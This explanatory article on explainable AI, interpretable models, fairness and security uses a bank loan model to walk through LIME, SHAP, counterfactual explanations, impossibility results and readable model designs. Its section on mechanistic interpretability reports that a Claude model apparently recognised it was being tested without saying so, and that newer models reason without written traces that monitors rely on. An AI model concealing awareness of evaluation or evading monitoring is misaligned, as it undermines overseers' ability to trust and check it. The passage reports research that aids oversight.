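# Explainable AI, interpretable models, ethical AI and AI security as separate goals in machine-learning governance

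## The four goals and the words for them

Explainable AI, interpretable models, ethical AI and AI security are four goals that companies, regulators and standards bodies set for machine-learning systems. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program works out a rule from examples instead of having a programmer write it. Banks use such rules to decide on loans, and courts use them to estimate who will reoffend. Policy documents often list the four goals together, and writers confuse them, especially the first two. But each goal concerns a different property, and a system can have one without the others.

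### A loan model

A bank wants to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. Its records show each past borrower's income, existing debt and number of missed payments, and whether the borrower paid the loan back. The first three are the inputs, which practitioners call features. Training is a search for the numbers in a formula. A program tries some numbers, compares the formula's output with what past borrowers did, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the errors. The result is a trained model, which the bank can apply to people who were not in its records. The model's output for a new applicant is a prediction, here an estimated chance of repayment. The bank then sets an approval threshold, such as lending only if the chance is at least 80%. A lower threshold would bring in more borrowers and more defaults.

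A small version, with invented numbers and with income and debt in thousands of dollars, looks like this:

score = 1.5 + 0.03 × income − 0.05 × debt − 0.8 × missed payments

chance of repayment = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The second line converts any score to a number between 0 and 1. Someone who earns $40,000, owes $20,000 and has missed two payments scores 1.5 + 1.2 − 1.0 − 1.6 = 0.1, which gives a chance of about 52%, and the bank refuses the loan. With no missed payments, the same person would score 1.7, or about 85%, and get the loan. Statisticians call this kind of model logistic regression. Lipton notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that FICO, the US credit-scoring company, trains credit models this way and cites interpretability as a reason.

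The bank could also train several hundred decision trees and add up their outputs. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions (is the debt above $15,000? has the applicant missed a payment?) that ends in a number. One tree is easy to read, but several hundred together are a black-box model, meaning that people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also counts a model as a black box if its owner keeps it proprietary. Under that definition, even the two-line formula above would be a black box to applicants if the bank kept it secret.

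People ask different questions about this model depending on their role. A refused applicant wants to know why the bank turned her down. An auditor may want to know whether anyone can follow the whole computation for any applicant. A fair-lending lawyer asks whether groups such as women and men fare equally, and will want a table of decisions and repayments by group. A security engineer asks whether someone can deceive the model with a doctored application, corrupt its training records, or copy it, and finds out by attempting these attacks. People can't answer any of these questions with the usual test, which compares the model's predictions with known outcomes on loans held back from training. Lipton traces the demand for interpretability to this gap between test scores and what people care about once a model is in use.

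### Where the list comes from

This list comes from H2O.ai, a company that sells machine-learning software. Its web page *Responsible Machine Learning* lists six themes of "responsible AI", four of which are the goals above. The company also gives an example tool for each.

| H2O.ai's term | What it means by it | Example tool |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | Being able to explain a model after someone has developed it | SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs |
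| Interpretable machine learning | Transparent model designs, and making models easier to understand | Explainable Boosting Machines, a type of model that people can read input by input |
| Ethical AI | Fairness between categories of people in a model's predictions | AIF360, a toolkit for measuring and reducing bias |
| Secure AI | Protecting models against insiders and cyber threats, as with other software | cleverhans, a library of attacks for testing models |

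The field uses these terms inconsistently. For example, the model that illustrates "interpretable" has "explainable" in its name. "Ethical AI" is also much narrower here than in everyday use and covers only fairness between groups.

The two remaining themes are human-centred AI, meaning how users interact with a system, and compliance, meaning that the system meets the regulations that apply to it. Compliance differs from the rest because a bank achieves it through the other goals, since a law can require an explanation, a fairness test or a security control.

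H2O.ai offered its list as a basis for discussion, and neither the list nor its definitions are a standard. A company brochure, *Responsible AI Overview* (2020), gives the same definitions of explainable AI and interpretability while advertising a product, Driverless AI, that it credits with "near complete transparency & accountability". The six themes also circulate as a Venn diagram, which O'Reilly's *Introduction to Responsible Machine Learning* reprints with credit to H2O.ai and to Benjamin Cox, a product marketing manager there. The O'Reilly chapter says that responsible machine learning is "not strictly defined yet". The list is useful because it separates themes that other lists combine, but researchers and government bodies use the same terms differently.

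### One sentence, several requirements

Suppose the bank's policy contains the sentence "The loan model must be interpretable." In H2O.ai's vocabulary, this requirement concerns the model's design, so the bank would have to replace the several hundred trees with something like the two-line formula.

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain a system to a person or present it "in understandable terms". Under this definition, the bank could keep its trees if some method presented their workings in terms people understand, but it would need evidence that people do understand them. One experiment the paper proposes is to give someone an explanation and a new input and test whether they can predict the model's output. The bank could run this experiment with its loan officers. The paper also distinguishes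 global interpretability, which is knowing the general patterns in a model, from local interpretability, which is knowing the reasons for one decision, such as the rejection of a loan application. The policy sentence does not specify which of the two the bank must provide, or to whom.

For Lipton, the sentence has no definite meaning until the bank chooses one. He separates transparency, which concerns how the model works, from post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else can be learned from it. He then divides transparency into three kinds. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and the model's numbers and work through every step in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input and each number has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for example whether anyone can prove that it settles on a single solution. The two-line formula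 does well on all three. With 600 inputs it would no longer be simulatable, and if those inputs were obscure combinations of account data it would no longer be decomposable either, though it would still be logistic regression. Lipton therefore denies that linear models or decision trees are inherently interpretable, and notes that a deep enough tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

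*Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning* (Hall, Gill and Schmidt, 2019) comes closest to H2O.ai's usage, as might be expected since Hall and Gill worked there. It uses "explainable ML" for mostly post-hoc techniques, and "interpretable models" for linear models, decision trees, rule-based models and constrained versions of black boxes. But it also describes interpretability "as enabled by interpretable models and post-hoc explanations", so a black box with a good explanation can have interpretability without being an interpretable model. A bank that quoted the paper in its policy would have to be careful to distinguish "interpretability" from "interpretable models".

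Rudin distinguishes more sharply between interpretable models and explained black boxes. For her, an interpretable model is usually one whose builders have constrained its form so that it is useful to someone or fits what people know about the field. In the loan case, they might require that the chance of repayment never rise as missed payments increase. She argues that no all-purpose definition is possible because what counts as readable depends on the domain. An explanation, as the term is now used, is a second model meant to reproduce most of what the black box does. Rudin would rather call many such outputs "summaries of predictions". She thinks high-stakes decisions should not rely on explained black boxes, so she would read the policy sentence as ruling out the trees, however good the explanation.

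The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary guide, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* ties explainability to the mechanisms underlying a system's operation and interpretability to the meaning of its output in light of its purpose. Put simply, explainability concerns "how" the system reached a decision and interpretability concerns "why". This comes close to swapping H2O.ai's terms. NIST puts the inner workings under explainability, while H2O.ai puts them under interpretability. For poor interpretability, NIST suggests describing why the system made a particular prediction, which H2O.ai would call explaining it. A bank following NIST could therefore satisfy the policy sentence with a well-written refusal letter, without removing any trees from its model.

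These differences confuse specialists too. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, says that papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability, and vice versa, and that "it is very difficult to follow the literature (even for us)". Policies would leave much less room for dispute if they used the terms "post-hoc explanation" and "interpretable model". A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. An interpretable model is built so that a person can follow how it computes its output without a separate method.

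The term "AI" itself has changed in US government documents. On 9 December 2026 NIST released a draft successor to its framework, titled "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0", where SI stands for "Super Intelligence". The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises US national banks, cites Executive Order 14434 in its guidance to examiners. It explains that the new term refers to the technologies previously called artificial intelligence as well as their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". An existing loan model built on logistic regression therefore counts as "SI" to the OCC. The definitions of "how" and "why" come from version 1.0 of the framework. In July 2025 the White House had already instructed NIST to remove that version's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

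### When two goals are separate

Two goals are separate if a system can meet either one without meeting the other. Progress on one may still help or hurt the other, but success at one does not prove success at the other.

NIST assumes that a system can meet one of these goals and fail another. It lists "highly secure but unfair systems" among the undesirable outcomes and warns that a transparent system need not be accurate, secure or fair. Hall and colleagues give an example from lending. They trained a model to predict credit-card default, under a constraint that makes it interpretable by their classification. Women received favourable predictions at 0.89 times the men's rate, a gap small enough to pass a common US rule of thumb. But among customers with favourable predictions, women defaulted at only 0.79 times the men's rate, a sign that men may have been getting credit they could not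 repay, possibly at women's expense. Reading the model would not have revealed this disparity, because it shows up only when someone counts outcomes by group. Conversely, a bank could equalise approval rates across groups with a model that nobody can interpret.

A model can also be interpretable without being secure, or the reverse. FICO chose a readable form of model, and Lipton describes how applicants can game it. Someone who asks for a higher credit limit and spends the same as before improves their debt ratio, and therefore their score, without becoming more able to repay. Conversely, a bank can put strict access controls around a model that its own staff do not understand.

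Explanation and interpretability are the hardest pair to separate. A model can clearly be explained without being interpretable. If the bank uses several hundred trees plus SHAP, the applicant gets a reason but nobody can read the model. It is less clear that a model can be interpretable without being explained, since Rudin holds that interpretable models provide their own explanations. However, they do so only for people who can see them. If the bank uses the two-line formula and sends refused applicants a letter without reasons, its staff have an interpretable model but the applicants have no explanation. Whether the two goals count as separate therefore depends on who is asking, which is not true of the other pairs.

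Doshi-Velez and Kim make an argument that weighs somewhat against separating these goals. They argue that people often cannot fully define a fair or safe system; nobody can list every way a credit score might discriminate, for example. Interpretability is then the fallback, because people who can see a system's reasoning can check it against standards they could not formalise. On this view, interpretability is more a means of checking the other goals than a separate goal. It is still distinct from fairness, however, and Doshi-Velez and Kim observe that researchers on fairness and privacy formalised their criteria and made progress without needing interpretability.

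Privacy is not one of the four goals. NIST lists it as a separate characteristic and takes it broadly to include freedom from intrusion and people's control over facets of their identity. A bank that collects more about its applicants than they agreed to has a privacy problem in this sense even if no one attacks its systems. The part of privacy that concerns a trained model belongs under security because the same attacks threaten both. NIST's list of common security concerns includes theft of the model and theft of training data through a system's public access points. Hall and colleagues tell auditors to test for both model stealing and membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a given person's record was in the training data. With the loan model, an attacker could learn that someone once borrowed from the bank.

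## Explaining a black-box model after it is trained

Suppose the bank uses its several hundred decision trees and refuses an applicant who earns $40,000, owes $20,000 and has missed two payments. Nobody can find the reason by reading the trees, but the bank can run the model as often as it likes on her application and on altered copies of it. The best-known post-hoc methods need little more than the results of these runs. LIME and SHAP use them to calculate feature attributions, which give each input a number for its share in the prediction. A counterfactual explanation is an altered application that the model would have approved.

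The two-line loan formula is a good practice case because it isn't a black box, so anyone can check an explanation of it by doing the arithmetic. The formula gives this applicant a 52% chance of repayment, and the bank requires 80%.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The idea is that even a very complicated model may behave simply in the immediate surroundings of one application. The bank supplies the application, access to the model's predictions, and a decision about how far "nearby" extends. The method then runs as follows:

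1. Make a large number of altered copies of the application by randomly changing the income, debt and missed payments.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the predictions.
3. Weight the copies by closeness to the original, so that a copy with an income of $41,000 counts for much more than one with $90,000.
4. Fit a linear model with only a few inputs to the weighted predictions. Its coefficients are the explanation.

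In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f is the black box, the sum runs over the altered copies z, π(z) is the weight of each copy, and Ω(g) is a penalty that grows with the number of inputs g uses.

Applied to the loan formula with a narrow neighbourhood, LIME would estimate that each missed payment lowers the applicant's chances by about 20 percentage points. For the same person with a clean record, the estimate would be about 10 points, because the curve that converts scores to chances is flatter at higher scores. So a LIME explanation of one application can't be carried over to the next.

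Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. For LIME, the usual measure is the average squared difference between g and f over the neighbourhood, which doesn't show how well they match outside it. For example, if the applicant took the 20 points literally, she would expect a clean record to raise her chance from 52% to 92%, but the formula gives 85%.

The neighbourhood has no correct width, and changing the width can change the coefficients. The copies are also random, so two runs on the same application can give different explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook such sources of uncertainty. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026), citing earlier work by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, makes the related complaint that nearly identical inputs can get very different explanations while the prediction stays the same. Two applicants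 with almost the same finances could then both be refused for different stated reasons.

### Shapley values and SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, a method based on game theory. The economist Lloyd Shapley had worked out how to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the difference between the model's prediction for this applicant and its average prediction.

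Let v(S) be the average prediction when only the inputs in the set S are known. With n inputs in total, the attribution of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when input i joins the known inputs. The first bracket makes the sum an average over all the orders in which the inputs could become known.

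Another model uses only income and debt to make a prediction for a different applicant, so the inputs can be considered in only two orders. The model's average prediction is 0.70. Its prediction is 0.60 when only her low income is known, 0.55 when only her high debt is known, and 0.30 when both are known.

| Order | Income's contribution | Debt's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.60 − 0.70 = −0.10 | 0.30 − 0.60 = −0.30 |
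| Debt, then income | 0.30 − 0.55 = −0.25 | 0.55 − 0.70 = −0.15 |
| Average | −0.175 | −0.225 |

The attributions add up to −0.40, the gap between 0.30 and 0.70. Lundberg and Lee proved that among methods that explain a prediction by adding up one number per input, only one solution has this property together with certain other desirable ones. That uniqueness is a large part of SHAP's appeal.

But the 0.70 is an average over some group of people, and someone has to choose the group. Suppose the bank compares this applicant only with other low-income applicants, whose average prediction is 0.60. Everyone in this group has a low income, so learning hers changes nothing, and the attribution for income is zero. The whole gap of −0.30 is now attributed to debt. Income has gone from nearly half of the explanation to none of it, although the applicant, the model and the prediction are unchanged.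 Both calculations are correct, but the first explains why she falls below the average applicant, and the second explains why she falls below the average low-income applicant. A bank that does not want to mention income in its letters could choose the second comparison, so an attribution is hard to interpret unless its reference population is stated.

Exact calculation soon becomes impractical, since thirty inputs have more than a billion subsets. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that stays fast as the number of inputs grows. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version, approximates the answer with a specially weighted LIME-style regression and assumes that the inputs are independent, which they rarely are in lending. The software may therefore average over people with a $12,000 income and a $500,000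 mortgage, about whom the model learned nothing in training. A separate version, Tree SHAP, uses the structure of decision trees and would suit the bank's model.

### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed leaving the model's workings alone and looking for a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. The search takes the application x and a target prediction y′, here 0.80, and looks for an altered application x′ that minimises

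λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term pulls the prediction toward the target, and the second keeps the altered application close to the real one. The search raises λ until the prediction is close enough to the target. Wachter and colleagues measure the distance d by adding up the changes in the inputs, each divided by how much that input typically varies between people. Without scaling, a change of one dollar would count as much as a change of one missed payment.

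For the applicant with the 52% chance, an income of $83,000 would have been enough, and so would a record with no missed payments. One missed payment combined with a debt of $10,000 would also have been just enough. All three statements are true, and which one counts as closest depends on how the features are scaled. They are not equally useful to her, because she can pay off debt but can't undo a missed payment.

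Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by running the altered application, which is an advantage over LIME and SHAP. The counterfactual holds only for the model as it stood at the time, and it may not predict the result of a real change in the applicant's circumstances. For example, a pay rise might come with a new job and a move, which could change other inputs.

### Disagreement and impossibility

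If the bank runs several of these methods on one refusal, they may give different main reasons for it. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They interviewed data scientists about what counts as a disagreement and turned the answers into measures, such as how far the lists of most important inputs overlap. When they applied these measures to six explanation methods on four datasets, the methods often disagreed. Of the people interviewed, 84% said they ran into the problem in their daily work, and practitioners often settled it with ad hoc rules, such as relying on a favourite method.

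A follow-up, *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), proposes training the model with a penalty for disagreement between explanation methods as well as for wrong predictions. A setting controls how much agreement matters. The bank would then have fewer conflicting explanations to reconcile, but it is less clear that the explanations would be better, since two methods can agree with each other and both misdescribe the model.

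Some of these problems are mathematical, so better software will not remove them. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods with two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. Linearity means that if a model only adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the attribution it would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks, have both properties.

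Suppose the bank predicts repayment from income alone, the average prediction is 0.70, and the applicant gets 0.52. Completeness forces income's attribution to be 0.52 − 0.70 = −0.18. The attribution would be the same whether the predicted chance of repayment rises steadily with income or dips just above her current income, so she can't tell from it whether a small raise would help or hurt.

The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. A user might look at the attributions to decide whether the prediction rises or falls with income near this applicant. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for sufficiently flexible models, including ordinary neural networks, no decision rule based on such attributions can guarantee better results than random guessing. The same holds for deciding whether the model is sensitive to an input at all. They point to a clinical-trial analysis in which researchers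 took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival, an inference that is invalid in general.

This worst-case result guarantees that the methods will mislead users about some models, but it doesn't show how often this happens with real ones. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on eight standard datasets of tables and images, and found that they can fail on average too. The gradient, which is the slope of the prediction at the applicant's own position, does better for very small changes. For larger changes, the researchers recommend running the model many times on the changes of interest. If the applicant wants to know whether a $5,000 raise would help, the bank should enter the raise and look at the result.

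A different limit appears when two inputs carry nearly the same information. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of inputs can then be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete. If the bank records both total debt and monthly debt payments, for example, many models will predict about equally well (researchers call such a collection a Rashomon set), but some will lean on total debt and others on monthly payments. A faithful ranking has to put total debt first for some models and monthly payments first for others, while a stable ranking has to stay the same for all of them. A complete ranking has to rank every pair, so it can't leave these two inputs unranked. The paper checks its four-line core proof, along with some 300 other theorems, in the proof assistant Lean.

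For an idealised version of boosted trees, which are trained one after another to correct earlier errors, the paper finds that the two inputs' attributions differ by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is their correlation. This factor is about five at a correlation of 0.9, although the formula needed a correction to match measurements. So the bank could retrain its model on slightly different data, keep the same accuracy, and find a different main reason for the same refusal. It could avoid this by treating the two inputs as one item called "debt". It could then no longer rank them against each other, but that seems a minor loss for a refusal letter.

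### Whether explanations help people

An explanation can have high fidelity to the model and still not help the person reading it. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed testing whether people given an explanation can predict the model's output on a new input. Another test is whether they can catch the model's errors.

Ribeiro and colleagues ran some of the earliest experiments on whether explanations help people judge a model. In one, they deliberately trained a bad image classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. Twenty-seven graduate students who had some machine-learning training saw ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow that it labelled a wolf. At first, 10 of the 27 trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw LIME explanations, which highlighted the snow, 3 trusted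 it and 25 mentioned snow. In another experiment, people recruited online compared two text classifiers and were asked to pick the one that would work better on new web pages. With the best version of LIME, 89% picked correctly.

Those are large effects, but the method's inventors ran the tests, and highlighting a patch of the image makes the planted error obvious. Later studies by other groups were less encouraging. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) compared five methods by having people predict models' outputs on text and tables, with and without explanations. They found clear benefits in very few cases. LIME helped with tables, the kind of data a bank has, but not with text. People's ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them.

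*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2021) tested whether explanations help people catch an AI's errors. People working with an AI assistant about as accurate as they were did better than people working alone, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the assistant's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. A loan officer who reviews refusals with a SHAP chart might also become more likely to accept the model's decision regardless of whether it is correct. There is decent evidence that explanations help trained people find a conspicuous flaw in a model, but much weaker evidence that they help anyone spot a single bad decision.

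### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

Suppose the refused applicant is sure she would have repaid. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) ask what she would need to get the refusal overturned. They distinguish contesting a decision, where a person thinks it was a mistake, from recourse, where a person accepts the decision and wants to know what to change.

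They distinguish two kinds of mistake. A refusal is *normatively* incorrect if she would have repaid. It is *epistemically* incorrect if her true chance of repayment, given her true income, debt and payment record, was above the bank's threshold. A refusal can be incorrect in one sense but not the other. For example, a person with a 60% chance may well repay, and the bank knowingly accepted some errors of that sort when it set the threshold at 80%. The actual decision depends on the model's estimate of her chance and whatever data the bank has on file, not directly on her true chance or whether she would repay.

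Scholars who hope that explanations will help people contest decisions usually have in mind decisions that conflict with common sense. For example, a counterfactual may show that a nearly identical applicant would have got the loan, which looks wrong because similar people should get similar decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that even if this rule is correct here, the mistake could be approving the other applicant, in which case the bank should have refused both. The rule also often fails in practice. A lender may properly treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, and any cut-off at 80% will separate some people who are almost the same.

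LIME gives even less. Suppose it shows that asking for a larger loan would raise her chance of approval, which seems backwards. If the relationship really should run the other way, the model's estimates must be wrong somewhere near her application. But this follows only if LIME's average squared error is smaller than the variation that the loan amount contributes to its simple model. Otherwise, the wrong sign could come from LIME's own fit. An estimate can also be wrong and still fall on the right side of the approval threshold. Anchors, a method that finds conditions under which the decision almost never changes nearby, fails in much the same way as counterfactuals. Nearly every model has errors somewhere, so proving that one exists near her application isn't enough to get her the loan.

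Freiesleben and colleagues then describe evidence that they think should overturn a decision by the bank's own standards.

A model may refuse a loan applicant because her data is wrong. If the bank's file contains two missed payments that belong to someone else with the same name, and the model approves her once they are removed, the bank has no good reason to stand by the refusal. To find this out, she needs to see her data and run the model on corrected values.

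A loan applicant may have information that the model doesn't use, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. A human loan officer could take it into account and overrule the model.

The bank could have trained many other models with equal justification, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random starting numbers. Such models can give different decisions for the same applicant, which is called predictive multiplicity. Suppose the bank trains 100 of them, and 65 refuse her while 35 approve. Whichever decision is correct, at least 35 models are wrong, so a model picked at random had at least a 35% chance of deciding her case wrongly.

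The multiplicity argument is limited because the guaranteed chance of error is the smaller of the two shares, so it can never be more than 50%. The argument can show the applicant that her refusal was partly a matter of luck, but not that approval would have been right. A bank might also answer that it had reasons to prefer its own model. The argument from wrong data is much stronger, but ordinary explanations are surprisingly bad at supporting it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and calls counterfactuals an inefficient tool for detecting errors in data or computation. For example, the bank could truthfully write that she would have got the loan with an income of $83,000 without mentioning the two missed payments that aren't hers.

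### What partial explanations are still good for

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* goes further and argues that an explanation that varies arbitrarily between similar cases is worse than none, because it gives a false impression of transparency. That seems right for a refusal letter that presents an unstable attribution as *the* reason for the decision, but the claim is harder to defend for every use of post-hoc explanation methods.

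In debugging, an explanation only has to suggest where to look. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a case from the work on LIME in which a forest of 500 decision trees distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 92.4% accuracy. LIME showed that the model relied on words like "Host", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. The model had learned a quirk of the dataset and would have failed elsewhere. A developer can confirm this by deleting the headers and testing again, so it matters little if some of the individual explanations were inaccurate. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* similarly treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks.

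Freiesleben and colleagues concede that a nearby error can be a starting point for an appeal, since a wrong decision can't occur without one. Their framework only tests whether the bank meets its own standards, but a person may want to object to the standards themselves. If an explanation shows that an applicant's neighbourhood counted against her, she can object to its use even if it does predict default. Whether the explanation also proves unfair treatment is a separate question. If the refusal letter lists the missed payments with their dates, she can also see that they aren't hers. This works because the letter includes the data, which a bank could easily add to any kind of explanation.

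Explanations can also give someone a reason for a decision. Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or change future decisions, and counterfactuals are best suited to the last of these. A person can use a statement like "We would have approved you with $10,000 less debt and one missed payment instead of two" without technical knowledge. The bank can also check this statement before sending it, more easily than it could check a claim about which input mattered most.

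### Looking inside large neural networks

All the methods so far compare a model's inputs with its outputs. Researchers who study large neural networks, especially the language models behind chatbots, also look inside the trained model for the causes of its behaviour, in a field called mechanistic interpretability. A network computes by passing long lists of numbers, called activations, from layer to layer. Researchers try to find patterns in the activations that represent something and to trace how one pattern produces the next.

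Suppressing a feature, or internal pattern, in a model and seeing how the output changes gives evidence about causes that a description of the feature can't. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives an example from one of its Claude models. When asked for the colour of grass, the model answered "Green", and two features became active. Both respond to the word "green" and promote green-related words, so either could have seemed to be the reason for the answer. Suppressing the first changed nothing, while suppressing the second changed the answer to "Red". The first turned out to concern colour codes. When the researchers asked for the code for green and suppressed that feature, the model gave the code for blue.

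Predicting which feature will matter is still difficult. The same researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, where only one in each group affected the answer, and had a Claude model rank the candidates. The model scored 0.446 with the standard descriptions, on a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing would average 0.5. Adding information about the later features each one connects to improved the score to 0.355, which is far from reliable.

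A newer approach, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), turns activations into text by training two copies of a language model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used this method to find cases in which the model had apparently recognised that it was being tested but had not said so. Fidelity is still a problem, because the training rewards more accurate reconstructions but doesn't explicitly reward true or readable descriptions. The researchers therefore checked their findings with other methods.

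Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, writes that Anthropic's team had mainly tried to fully understand how networks work, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now favours research that can help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, because a complete account has proved difficult while translating activations into text is going well. This research has also become more urgent, because developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour and newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than its predecessors at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic now uses tools that read activations in its production monitors, but Lindsey reports that the tools are not yet reliable enough to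 be a primary line of defence.

Google DeepMind's team had similarly shifted a year earlier from ambitious reverse-engineering toward problems it could solve directly, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Some researchers still pursue the larger aim. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a working hypothesis from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers were wrong to think networks jumble unrelated concepts in single neurons, the basic units of a network. Cammarata reports that almost none of the last-layer neurons in an early image model made sense, but that 99% to 100% do with ordinary improvements to the architecture, and that most neurons in very large models are understandable too.

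If that holds up, researchers could study networks directly, without training a second model to untangle them. Their tools would not necessarily be better. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons were more useful for diagnosis. Most of the tested methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge appeared only to hide it, and the neurons helped show how those methods hid it.

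## Building models that people can read directly

The bank could avoid most problems with post-hoc explanations by using a model that people can read directly. The model's builders might limit how many inputs it uses or how the inputs can combine. Point scorecards, small decision trees and additive models are all readable and suit the tables of data that banks keep.

### Point scorecards

A scorecard assigns whole-number points for a few facts about a person and converts the total into a risk estimate. Rudin gives one that estimates the risk of a new arrest within three years of leaving prison. It adds one point for each of three facts about earlier arrests and one for being 18 to 24 years old, and subtracts one for being 40 or older.

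| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

These risks lie on the same curve as the chances in the loan formula, with the score shifted by one. The scorecard is therefore a logistic regression with small whole numbers as weights, and a loan officer could work out the score from a similar one in their head.

Criminologists were writing scorecards by hand as early as 1928, when one of them counted being a "recent immigrant" toward the risk of breaking parole. In the machine-learning version, a program chooses the facts and the points by minimising

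average prediction loss + λ × number of facts used

The points must be whole numbers from −10 to 10, and λ sets the penalty for each extra fact. The bank can't just round the weights of an ordinary logistic regression, because in the loan formula the weights of 0.03 for income and 0.05 for debt would both become zero, and only missed payments would count. It can't try every scorecard either, since 20 candidate facts allow about 3 × 10²⁶ of them. Rudin describes an algorithm, RiskSLIM, that rules out most scorecards in bulk and finds the best or nearly the best one within minutes if the number of candidate facts is moderate. One of her collaborators had spent months attempting the same task by hand.

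Such searches were much less practical twenty years ago. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) report that leading software now solves one common class of these problems between a thousand and a million times faster than in the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware.

### Small decision trees

A decision tree ends in leaves, the points where it gives its answer. To keep a tree small, its builders can choose the one that minimises

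share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of leaves

Suppose the bank sets λ at 0.005. A tree with four leaves and 20% error scores 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22. A tree with eight leaves and 19% error scores 0.19 + 0.04 = 0.23, so the smaller tree wins. The larger one would win if λ were below 0.0025. The bank can't determine the right value from the data, because λ is the amount of extra error it will accept to remove one leaf.

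The usual methods for training decision trees, such as CART from 1984, pick whichever question looks most useful at each step and never revisit earlier choices, rather than searching for the best tree overall. Rudin warns that the resulting tree may use 200 conditions where five would have given the same accuracy. If the tree predicts badly, its builders can't tell whether small trees are unsuitable for the problem or the method missed a good one.

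Newer algorithms can find a provably best solution. One of them, CORELS, produces rule lists, which are decision trees with a single main branch. It took less than a minute to produce a model from records in Broward County, Florida. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. According to Rudin, its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use for bail and parole decisions and that uses more than 130 factors.

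### Additive models

The loan formula subtracts 0.8 for every missed payment, whether it is the first or the fifth. A generalized additive model drops this restriction and learns a separate curve for each input:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, which for loans is the chance of repayment p. The function g converts E[y] to a score, which for loans is log(p / (1 − p)), the inverse of the second line of the loan formula. β₀ is a starting value, and fⱼ is the curve for input xⱼ. In the loan formula every curve is a straight line. An additive model might instead learn that the first missed payment lowers the score by 0.2 and the second by another 1.4. People read the model by looking at one graph per input.

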